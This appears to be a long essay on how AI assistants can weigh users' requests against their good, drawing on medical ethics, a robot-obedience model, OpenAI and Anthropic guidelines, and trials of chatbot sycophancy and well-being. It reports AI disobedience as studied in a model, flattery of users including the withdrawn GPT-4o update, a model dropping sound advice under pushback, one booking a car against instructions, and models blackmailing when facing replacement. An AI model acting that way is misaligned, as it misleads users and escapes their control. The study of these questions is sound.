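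Needs-aware AI avoids several problems with the clinical concept of need. It isn't limited to health, and it doesn't depend on ranking patients for treatment. Watkins and Human have a good reason for proposing it, since developers find it easier to learn what people desire than what they need, and commercial pressure encourages them to stop at desires.

The difficulty is saying where the needs come from. Watkins and Human favour a richer definition, in which needs are gaps between desired and current achievements. If Ana decides which achievements are desirable, her needs depend on her wants, and the assistant still has to learn her preferences. If someone else decides, Ana may reasonably ask what gives them the right. Watkins and Human also warn that without a precise concept of need, AI will merely serve passing wants, cravings and passions. But a couple's wish to live in the same country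 is not a passing craving, and a person could function without it.

Human and Watkins admit there is no agreed definition of need and doubt that a single one is feasible. They offer their ideas as the start of a discussion and do not test a system. Their proposal gives developers a reason to track needs as well as wants, but not a way to replace one with the other.

### What an assistant can take from medicine

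Separating severity from urgency, as Wiggins did for needs in general, is one clinical habit that is useful even without the clinical concept of need. Solberg and colleagues describe a dangerously cold finger, which may need treatment at once although losing it wouldn't be a severe harm. The nerve disease ALS is very severe but not urgent. For Solberg and colleagues, urgency requires a chance to act before an irreversible loss, so strokes became more urgent, though arguably no more severe, when better treatments arrived. Ana's missing insulin would be a severe problem throughout the week before her trek, but it becomes urgent as the last pharmacy on her route is about to close, so the assistant should time its reminder by the pharmacy's hours.

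Doctors have also found that patients often change their minds once they know more. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* reports that 40% fewer men prefer surgery for an enlarged prostate after learning about the risk of sexual dysfunction. In a British randomised trial, 38% of women who received a decision aid and an interview about their preferences had surgery for abnormal menstrual bleeding, compared with 48% of the others. In a Toronto trial, a decision aid reduced the share of patients with stable angina who preferred surgery from 75% to 58%. The interview may have contributed as much to the British result as the information did. Still, such large changes in such serious decisions suggest that a first request is a weak guide to what someone would want if informed. But information doesn't determine the choice by itself, since most of the Toronto patients who received the aid still preferred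 surgery.

Consent is useful for actions that an assistant takes without asking each time. Sandman and Munthe (2009), in *Shared Decision Making, Paternalism and Patient Choice*, hold that a patient can authorise a doctor to decide for her, but only if she does so voluntarily, explicitly and in advance, understands what she is agreeing to, and can withdraw without penalty. Guessing her wishes correctly isn't enough. They count it as paternalism when an oncologist decides on a mastectomy without consulting the patient, even if she happens to want one. Ana could authorise her assistant to reorder insulin whenever she has less than two weeks' supply, which would be very different from the assistant having a parcel waiting at a mountain hut without her knowledge.

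Shared decision-making goes further, because doctor and patient decide together. On the account Sandman and Munthe start from, both take part, exchange information, express their preferences and agree on a treatment. Sandman and Munthe add that doctor and patient should each be able to challenge the other's reasoning and change their own mind. If they cannot agree, the doctor may accept a plan she thinks is second best, so that the patient will follow it and keep coming back. Lily's doctor does this when she settles for less alcohol and somewhat more careful use of insulin, but Lily doesn't keep to the compromise either.

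Suppose Ana wants to leave her spare insulin at home to save weight. The assistant could explain that insulin can freeze in the mountains and ask what else she could do without, and they might settle on a smaller spare supply that a friend carries. But Lily's doctor can examine Lily again, adjust the plan, and is trained to judge how much risk it involves. Ana's assistant can't examine Ana, so it should suggest that she check with her own doctor before she settles on an amount.

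## Acting when a request and the user's good conflict

Ana and her assistant have a week to discuss her spare insulin, but when she asks it at eleven at night to unblock her video app, she expects an answer at once. The assistant has some evidence, mainly her earlier request for the block, that she would rather not have the desire behind this request, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The assistant has options besides obeying and refusing.

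### Five ways to respond

The assistant could comply, comply and tell her something, ask a question first, delay, or decline. Each response interferes with her request more than the one before it.

Complying is right for most requests, because most are sensible and users shouldn't have to justify themselves to get a train ticket. It also doesn't require the AI to judge what is good for Ana. But if her request was a mistake, she finds out only afterwards.

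The assistant can also do as the user asks and add something she may not know. For example, it could book the 6:40 and mention that the 7:10 also arrives by ten. She gets her seat immediately and can still change it. This works badly when she can't undo the action, since a warning that comes with a non-refundable ticket is too late. And if every action came with a note, she would soon stop reading the notes.

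A question gives her the same information while she can still use it. Answering takes her a moment, and the question achieves nothing if she confirms everything without reading. The assistant can just remind her that she asked for the block, but asking whether she wants to let herself down again would pressure her.

Delay helps with urges that fade, because Ana doesn't have to resist them when she is least able to. But if a request has a deadline, a long enough delay amounts to a refusal. The assistant must also tell her that it is delaying rather than pretend that the network is slow, which would be a lie.

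Declining protects her even if she insists, so it takes the decision away from her. How serious this is depends on what else she can do. If she can lift the block herself in her phone's settings, a refusal delays her by only a minute, but if only the assistant can lift it, she is locked out. Refusal is easiest to justify when a request would harm someone else, or when the harm to the user would be grave and permanent and there is good reason to think she isn't choosing freely.

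Ariely (2026), in *When Is It OK to Decide for Other People?*, lists four conditions that make him more comfortable with paternalism: the decision is big, it is hard to reverse, people can't easily learn from experience, and one side knows much more than the other. When all four hold, he favours setting a sensible default for everyone, "Not a prison, a standard." Leaving insulin behind on a trek clearly meets the first three. One evening of videos hardly meets any, but a year of them matters more, and if Ana has blocked and unblocked the app six times, she may not be learning much from experience. The conditions therefore give the assistant some reason to raise the subject but hardly any to refuse.

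### The unblocking calculation

Let p be the chance that Ana has a considered reason for wanting the app back, such as a new job that involves making videos. If she has no such reason, the request is an impulse. The table gives made-up values for three of the responses.

| Response | Value if considered | Value if impulsive | Expected value at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | −6 | 0.4 |
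| Ask first | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Keep it blocked | −10 | 4 | −1.6 |

Complying has an expected value of 10p − 6(1 − p), or 16p − 6. Asking has an expected value of 6p + 2, and keeping the app blocked has one of 4 − 14p. Complying therefore beats asking only if p is above 0.8, and keeping the app blocked beats asking only if p is below 0.1. If the assistant can't ask, it should comply whenever p is above one third.

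Because asking is best over such a wide range, the assistant doesn't need a precise estimate of p. If p is really 0.4, it will make the right choice with any estimate between 0.1 and 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 would lead it to comply, which is 4 units worse than asking, and an estimate of 0.05 would lead it to refuse, which is 6 units worse. In this example, asking unnecessarily is never more than 2 units worse than the best choice, but refusing when Ana certainly has a good reason leaves her 20 units worse off than complying would.

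These figures overstate the value of asking, however, because they assume that the question always stops an impulsive request. If Ana has a considered reason, being asked reduces the value of getting the app from 10 to 8, a loss of 2. If the request is an impulse, asking is worth 2, which is the value of keeping the block, 4, minus the same loss. If the question stops only half of impulsive requests, asking is worth −3 on average when the request is impulsive, and 1.4 overall at p = 0.4. It is still the best response, but now only for values of p between 0.28 and 0.6. If the question stopped fewer than 30% of impulsive requests, asking would never be best. A designer should therefore find out how often such questions change anyone's mind before relying on them.

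### When it pays to disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analysed a more general version of this choice. Some disobedience is desirable. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

In a model by Milli and colleagues, a person gives a robot an order and the robot then decides what to do. The two share a goal, but only the person knows how much each feature of an outcome matters, so the robot has to learn this from her orders. She makes mistakes, though serious ones are less likely than slight ones. Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is how much better it does for her, on average, than if it had followed the order.

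They prove that a robot can do better on average than an obedient one only if it sometimes disobeys. If the robot has a correct model of the person and chooses the best action given everything it has learned from her orders, it never does worse on average than an obedient one. It always obeys only if she never makes a mistake. As it learns more, it obeys fewer of her mistaken orders, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants, because her orders are less reliable evidence.

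This depends on the robot having the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the person. Robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still ended up with the full advantage over simply following orders.

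Missing features are damaging because they can lead an assistant to overrule a reasonable request. Suppose the assistant thinks that Ana cares only about price and journey time. The 6:10 train costs $20 and takes 60 minutes, the 6:40 costs $30 and takes 70, and the 7:10 costs $40 and takes 80. No way of weighing price against time makes the 6:40 the single best choice, because any weighting that favors it over one of the other trains favors the third train even more. If Ana asks for the 6:40, an assistant that always acted on its own estimate would overrule her, although she may want to travel with her friend. The assistant should instead infer that its model is missing something.

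Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot obeys for an initial period, which was ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action using those weights. With the right features, it nearly always would. If it often wouldn't, it is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. In their simulations, robots that used this test did better than the others when features were missing and just as well when none were. The test requires a robot that looks for the weights that make the orders most likely. In theory, this robot is slightly worse than the ideal one, but it isn't misled by a wrong guess about how often the person makes mistakes.

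The unblocking example has the same structure. At p = 0.4, an assistant with the right estimate gains 4 units by asking instead of obeying. But suppose p is 0.9 and the assistant misreads Ana's history and estimates it at 0.05. It then keeps the app blocked, which has an expected value of −8.6, when obeying would have had an expected value of 8.4.

Other assumptions in the analysis fit Ana less well. Milli and colleagues assume that the person knows what she wants and that her mistakes are random, though they note that real people aren't like this. If Ana is wrong about the app, she is wrong late at night and always in the same direction. She may also want two incompatible things, in which case no single set of weights is correct. And she may care about making her own decisions. A designer who left that feature out of the model would build an assistant that obeys her less than it should.

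Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then. Researchers still cite the analysis, for example in *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark on disobedient robots, but it predates today's assistants, which can ask questions and explain themselves. Developers now often train a model to follow a written description of how it should behave, instead of having it infer a reward function from orders. In *SIGMA* (2026), Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues had a model write its own training dilemmas from such a description. The dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one fact that changed what the model should do, such as whether someone had authorised an action. Training on them made the model much less likely to blackmail people or leak information in a test where it faced replacement. That test is very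 different from a decision about a video app, but a designer could use similar pairs for requests like Ana's, with her new job mentioned in only one version.

### Correcting a means or overriding an end

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for her own good, and the usual objection is that people have a right to run their own lives, even badly.

Interference is less objectionable when it corrects a person's mistake about means than when it overrides their ends. In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Someone may grab him without really infringing his liberty, because he wants to get across and doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knew about the danger and wanted to take the risk anyway, stopping him would override what he wants. Mill thought that when the danger was uncertain, others should warn the man and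 let him decide.

This distinction justifies much of what Ana's assistant does. If the 6:40 no longer connects with her flight, telling her so helps her do what she was already trying to do. So does putting insulin on her packing list, unless she means to go without it. The app is harder to classify. If Ana opens it to relax and it leaves her tense, she is mistaken about the means. But if she knows she will be tired tomorrow and thinks the evening is worth it, the assistant could stop her only by overriding one of her ends.

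A paternalist can describe almost any end as a mistaken means. He could argue that everyone wants a good life, so a person who stays up late has miscalculated how to get one. A designer can guard against this by asking what the user would do if she knew the facts. If Ana hears that the app tends to leave her tense and still wants it, the assistant has no factual mistake left to correct, and continuing to refuse would mean ranking her ends for her. She may still be acting on an urge, and that could justify a delay, but the assistant should not present a concern about her self-control as a correction of fact.

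Philosophers have had the same argument about needs. Critics of distribution according to need worry that an outside body would have to decide what people need, and would either get it wrong or push people around. Griffin's example of scholars who prefer a library extension to exercise equipment supports this criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his point is that the scholars should judge how much their health counts against everything else they care about, because their own well-being is at stake. Similarly, an assistant could have all the facts about Ana's sleep right and still have no standing to decide how much sleep an enjoyable evening is worth.

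Critics also fear that people who rely on others to meet their needs will stop trying to do so themselves. Ana might come to depend on the block and never learn to put her phone down without it. That is possible, though asking for a block is also a way of controlling how she spends her evenings.

Defenders of needs reply that the critics assume people will have no say in what they need. In Braybrooke's account and in Doyal and Gough's, people help decide what they need, so paternalism is a fault of some procedures, not of needs as such. This seems right, and participation is easier to arrange for one user than for a population. Ana can tell the assistant how much sleep she needs and what should count as a bad week. But her participation doesn't settle what the assistant should do at eleven o'clock, because she took part when she asked for the block and is taking part again now.

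### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have published documents that deal with this conflict. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI released a revised Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models must understand people's intentions and values, beyond their specific instructions, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Supporting human agency, one of the Spec's five values, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

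The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passages most relevant to Ana. In them, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in situations nobody foresaw, while one that privately decides what a person "really" wants replaces her judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to new information or time for reflection, and to raise such points when appropriate. For instance, it can help someone about to send an angry email consider whether she might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

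One of the Spec's examples closely resembles Ana's request. A user tells the model not to let him order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask him once and place the order if he confirms the exception. It should order cupcakes for his child's class without asking. Mowshowitz reports that if the user says from the start that he wants the cake despite his earlier instruction, the model should order it, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person. Under this rule, Ana's assistant would remind her of the block and lift it if she said yes.

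The unblocking calculation mostly supports asking once and then complying if Ana confirms. Suppose she always confirms a considered request and confirms an impulsive request half the time. If p was 0.4 before the question, her confirmation raises it to about 0.57, well above the threshold of one third at which unblocking becomes better than refusing. Refusing after she confirms would be better only if p had started below 0.2.

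OpenAI gives other examples in which the model knows something relevant to the user's good. In one, quoted by Mowshowitz, a user orders pad Thai, and an old order confirmation shows that he has a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note to the order, neither ignoring the allergy nor disclosing it to the restaurant without asking. Mowshowitz finds the example odd, since someone with that allergy would hardly order pad Thai. The same approach would suit the case of Ana's insulin well, though. When a user compares job offers, the model may draw on priorities he mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes these assumptions visible and lets him correct them (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). Clubic reports that when the model books a business trip within an agreed budget and time limit, it must not exceed either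 one, even if that would serve the user's interests. So OpenAI allows the model to use what it knows about a user's good to inform his choice, but not to go beyond what he has authorised.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses the same questions with fewer rules and more explanation. Anthropic wants Claude to attend to people's immediate wants and the deeper goals behind them, interpreting requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and give weight to their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If a legal activity endangers only the person who asks for help with it, Claude should generally favour her autonomy. Anthropic also warns against technology that serves people's short-term impulses but harms their long-term interests, and accepts a user's reliance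 on Claude if she would endorse it on reflection.

An assistant built on either document would probably remind Ana of the block and then unblock the app. The documents might lead to different behaviour if she confirmed an exception every night for a month. Under OpenAI's rule for the lava cake, the assistant would unblock the app each night she confirmed. Anthropic's emphasis on flourishing and on what a person would endorse seems to give the assistant more reason to bring up the pattern, although OpenAI's passage on reflection would allow that too. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI generally uses principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. A rule is easier for Ana to predict and complain about, but judgement copes better with cases the rules don't cover. Neither document guarantees how a model will act. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models don't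 yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Mowshowitz objects that the rule for sweets lets people escape their own instructions too easily. He thinks they should be able to bind themselves more firmly, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or at least to make undoing the instruction a considerable nuisance. He has a point, because a block that one word can lift gives little protection to someone with a strong urge. But a very firm block could trap Ana after her circumstances had changed. When she first asks for the block, the assistant could let her choose whether a later request to lift it should lead to a question, an hour's wait, or a refusal until morning. An hour's wait would outlast many urges, would be only a minor inconvenience if she had a new job, and would be interference she had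 chosen herself.

### An adviser that reasons with the user

One question isn't enough to tell whether Ana has changed her mind or is giving in. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes that AI advisers work this out with the user, which he calls co-reasoning. His adviser keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and gives advice meant to bring her closer to being that person.

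The difficulty comes when Ana rejects the second model. Suppose the assistant has recorded that she wants to go to bed earlier, and she says she doesn't care about that. The assistant may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed, or she may still care and be denying it because the videos are tempting. If the assistant always keeps the old record, it will miss real changes, but if it accepts whatever she says, it will go along with every lapse. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

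His solution is for the assistant to ask for reasons. Provided that Ana is sincere and knows herself well, the record is probably wrong if she says she never cared about early nights, and she has probably changed if she says she no longer cares. The assistant can ask what prompted the change and point out where her words and her behaviour don't match. It should ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and apparently unmotivated than when it is slight and has an obvious cause. Ana only has to show that her view of watching videos really has changed, not that watching them is worthwhile. The assistant must also justify its doubts, and it isn't allowed to veto her decision. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, it should leave its models as they are.

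Lang gives the benefit of the doubt to the view a user has endorsed after deliberation, but he still lets it be challenged. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, and an adviser loyal to Huck's considered values would have urged him to turn Jim in. An apparent lapse may be the beginning of a better view. Lang also follows the philosopher Agnes Callard in thinking that some conflicts go too deep for deliberation to resolve. For a would-be vegetarian who still loves meat, the taste matters from one point of view and counts for nothing from the other, so she isn't weighing two goods on one scale. If so, conversation can make the conflict clear to her, but she has to decide which point of view to live by.

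One serious worry about this proposal is that the adviser will influence the values it is supposed to discover. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, and if Ana's assistant tells her that she values sleep and she believes it, she may start to. Lang accepts that some influence is unavoidable, and suggests that advisers should by default stick to factual claims worded as neutrally as possible. He also argues that advertisers, friends and social media already influence people, usually without aiming at values those people have endorsed. That is true, but the adviser, unlike most friends, is available at every hour and has a record of everything Ana has said to it, and a company with something to sell may own it.

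The other worry is that reasoning takes effort. An assistant that made Ana defend her request at eleven at night would in effect be delaying her, and a fluent user would get her app back sooner than a tired or inarticulate one with equally good reasons. Lang acknowledges that designers need to do more for people with little self-insight or little capacity for long discussions. His argument is also purely philosophical, and he doesn't test such an adviser on anyone.

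Having the conversation at a better time would help with the effort but not with the influence. At night, the assistant could remind Ana of the block once and lift it if she confirmed. At noon the next day, it could tell her how often she had lifted the block that month, ask whether she still wanted it, and offer her the hour's wait. If she said the evenings were worth it, the assistant could delete the block and stop asking.

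## Testing whether pleased users are better off

Suppose the company behind Ana's assistant tests two versions. One lifts the block on her video app as soon as she asks, and the other first reminds her that she asked for the block. At eleven at night, users would probably rate the first version higher. To find out whether it also leaves them better off, the company needs to measure separately how they fare afterwards and compare the results with those of similar people who used the other version. Ratings are much quicker to collect, and in April 2025 OpenAI released an update partly because of them, then withdrew it within days.

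### Ratings on the spot

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT, on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28, because the updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had trained the update with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

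Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, since it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had rewarded flattery in training. Users' reactions after the release were still useful. OpenAI monitored public feedback, among other things, over the following weekend, and by Sunday it had decided to act. A thumbs-up for one pleasant answer and a complaint after two days of flattery are both evidence of what people want, but the complaint is based on more experience. The episode shows that a flattering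 model can pass a test based on ratings, but not how much harm the model did, because OpenAI published no measure of how users fared.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both whether people liked flattering answers and how those answers affected them. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. One set of test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time.

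The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. People who talked to the flattering model rated its answers about 9% higher and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or try to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 75% of those who had received critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

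Another experiment tested whether it helps to know that advice comes from an AI. Participants read identical answers, but the researchers told some that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had. People trusted the answer less if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Labeling Ana's assistant as an AI would therefore probably not protect her from its flattery.

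These experiments measured opinions and intentions within minutes of the advice, so they can't show what happened to anyone's friendships. They also compared flattering answers with disapproving ones and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than flattery raising it. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral answers, but readers often took them as approval.

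Willingness to apologise is also an uncertain measure of the user's own welfare. A crowd had judged the user to be in the wrong in the invented conflicts, but nobody had judged the real ones, so the critical model may have persuaded some people to apologise for things that weren't their fault. An apology may also benefit its recipient more than the user. The experiments are strong evidence that people prefer answers that make them surer of themselves when they are wrong, but weaker evidence that those answers leave them worse off.

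### Trials that last for weeks

A longer trial can measure loneliness or mood before and after people use a system. If researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the system, the groups should be alike at the start, so a difference between them at the end probably comes from the version they used.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which MIT and OpenAI researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the revised analysis, the assigned conditions made no significant difference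 to any of these. But people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people.

The first version of the paper reported that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time on the chatbot. This comparison is risky because being assigned text or voice affected how long people used the chatbot. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users, while someone who talked to the expressive voice for that long was typical. Comparing the two loses much of the benefit of assigning people to text or voice at random.

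The finding about heavy users is also hard to interpret. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chatbot has no effect on anyone, and that 30 of every 100 participants have a bad month for other reasons, such as a break-up. If 40% of those people become heavy users, compared with 20% of the rest, then 12 of the 26 heavy users (46%) will have had a bad month, compared with 18 of the 74 light users (24%). Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that wouldn't remove a difference that arose during the month. Heavy use may still be a useful sign that someone is struggling, even if it isn't the cause.

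The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one helped or harmed people overall. Participants also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, so the results may not apply to people who talk to one all evening.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether an AI that behaves like a friend is good for people. They made five versions of one model using a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. The versions ranged from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed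 personal matters and others politics.

The team measured liking and wanting separately. For liking, participants rated after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. For wanting, they reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and at the end of the study how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. Meanwhile, sadness at parting grew, and grew faster with the warm versions. People who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship later, though they didn't find it any more helpful.

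Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated effect was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). This makes a large average effect in either direction unlikely. Warmth had no detectable effect on loneliness and social connection either. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

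Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. That figure isn't alarming by itself, because about 28% would have shown this pattern by chance if the two trends had been unrelated. Comparing versions gives better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when warmth was combined with personal conversations.

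The trial shows designers how misleading first impressions can be. A company that collected ratings after one conversation would overestimate how much people would enjoy the warm model a month later. But the researchers set the length and number of the conversations, so they relied mostly on self-reports to measure how much people wanted to talk to the AI. They also used an older and much smaller model than the ones companies now offer.

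Some trials have had favourable results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being, in a randomised trial at several institutions. Positive mood increased among people who had the app, and their loneliness fell faster than the control group's. The analysis counted everyone who received the app, including people who hardly opened it, rather than only its keenest users. The app seemed to increase good moods more than it reduced bad ones.

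Giving up AI can also help. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 people went without AI for 14 days and 319 for one day. The 14-day group became less lonely and spent more time with others. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers, and a loneliness scale doesn't measure whether their work got harder. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people, but people who turn to a companion may already be withdrawing from others.

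These findings are compatible. An app designed for well-being can help people compared with having no app, and people who go two weeks without any AI can become less lonely because they take their questions to colleagues and friends instead. The company behind Ana's assistant can't infer from either result how its own product affects users.

Even a good trial can miss rare harms. Suppose a system seriously harms one user in 1,000. A trial with 1,000 users would have a 37% chance of including nobody who was harmed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week at the time of the withdrawn update, and one in 1,000 would be half a million people. Trials therefore need to run alongside a way for users to report harm.

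### What people click on and what they say they want

Another kind of test compares what a system selects with what users say they want to see. It is cheaper than a trial, and it can show whether a system that learns from users' behaviour serves the preferences they would state.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this for Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that each user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting how people would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. Users saw both sets mixed together in random order, and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

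Overall, people valued the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They valued its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets it selected were also angrier and more hostile to political opponents, and left people feeling worse about those opponents. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend longer on the site. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted, at least for politics.

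Readers also reported feeling a little happier after reading the algorithm's tweets, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less upset, because they assumed that companies keep whatever brings users back. People also seem to come back for things that upset them.

The team then ranked the tweets shown to each user by what she said she wanted to see. This made the feed less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. So following stated preferences can also do harm, if hearing mainly from people they agree with is bad for users or for others. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side.

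The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to rearrange, and half of those came from the algorithm. A company could choose from far more, including civil tweets from political opponents that readers might welcome. The audit also measured reactions to single tweets on one occasion. The feelings the audit recorded may not last, since Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on hostility between political groups over up to three months.

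A similar audit for Ana could compare the videos the app plays next with the ones she says at noon that she would like to watch. A large gap would suggest the app isn't serving her considered preferences, but it wouldn't show whether those preferences are good for her.

### Finished tasks and unmet needs

Many tests of assistants check whether they complete a task, such as writing a program that works. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether the assistant met the user's needs along the way. It tested 20 models on 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. Another model played the user, following a description of a character, such as a programmer who learns best from examples. The assistant never saw the description and had to respond to whatever the simulated user said.

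In coding, the assistants produced a working program in 4,594 of the conversations that had a score for needs, but they left at least one need partly or wholly unmet in 43.8% of these. The rate was 22.3% for a user who wanted detailed, precise code and 66.7% for one who wanted plain language. One assistant wrote a correct program but wrongly explained the step the user had asked about. The 43.8% figure makes the failures sound worse than they were, because missing part of one need was enough to count. Each of the 20 models earned between 83% and 97% of the available credit for needs in coding.

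An assistant can also satisfy the user while failing the task. In a finance case, a simulated client objected to sound investment advice without offering any new facts. GPT-6 Astra withdrew the advice, which lowered its task score from 64.8 to 53.4, though it received full credit for meeting the client's needs. Most other models that had started with the preferred answer also abandoned it. Scoring only how well the models met the client's needs would have rewarded these reversals, much as users' ratings rewarded flattery.

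The travel cases show how a model can get full credit for a task while ignoring the user. Gemini 3.7 booked a rental car that the user had asked to keep provisional, and received full credit for the task and none for needs. Another model, Kimi, asked for confirmation first and received full credit for both. This somewhat supports asking Ana a question before acting on a guess, although the users were simulated and real users may tire of questions.

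This test scores an assistant only on needs that the user has expressed, which are close to what other researchers would call stated preferences. The consequences are clearest in health, where GPT-6 Sol met 98.5% of patients' expressed needs but covered only 41% of what a good consultation should ask about. An assistant like that could format Ana's packing list exactly as she wished and never ask whether she takes any medicine.

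In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) measured how well LLMs support autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs of self-determination theory, which people have whether or not they mention them. GPT-4.1 played seven people who had just learned that a relative had dementia, and each asked four models for advice. GPT-5.4 then scored how far the conversations supported or frustrated each need, on scales from 1 to 7.

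| Model | Support for autonomy | Support for competence | Support for relatedness | Average support minus frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.29 | 5.14 | 5.10 | 4.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.90 | 5.86 | 5.05 | 4.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.90 | 4.38 | 4.52 | 3.52 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.76 | 3.67 | 3.86 | 1.73 |

Newer models have replaced these, so the ranking matters less than the failures all four shared. The models used between 1.8 and 3.3 words for every word from the person in distress, and their average turns ran from about 280 to 590 words. They also tended to suggest solutions before learning much about the situation. People in acute distress can't take in much information, so crisis workers listen first. The models almost never rushed past an emotional disclosure and rarely overstepped their role, though the researchers had feared both.

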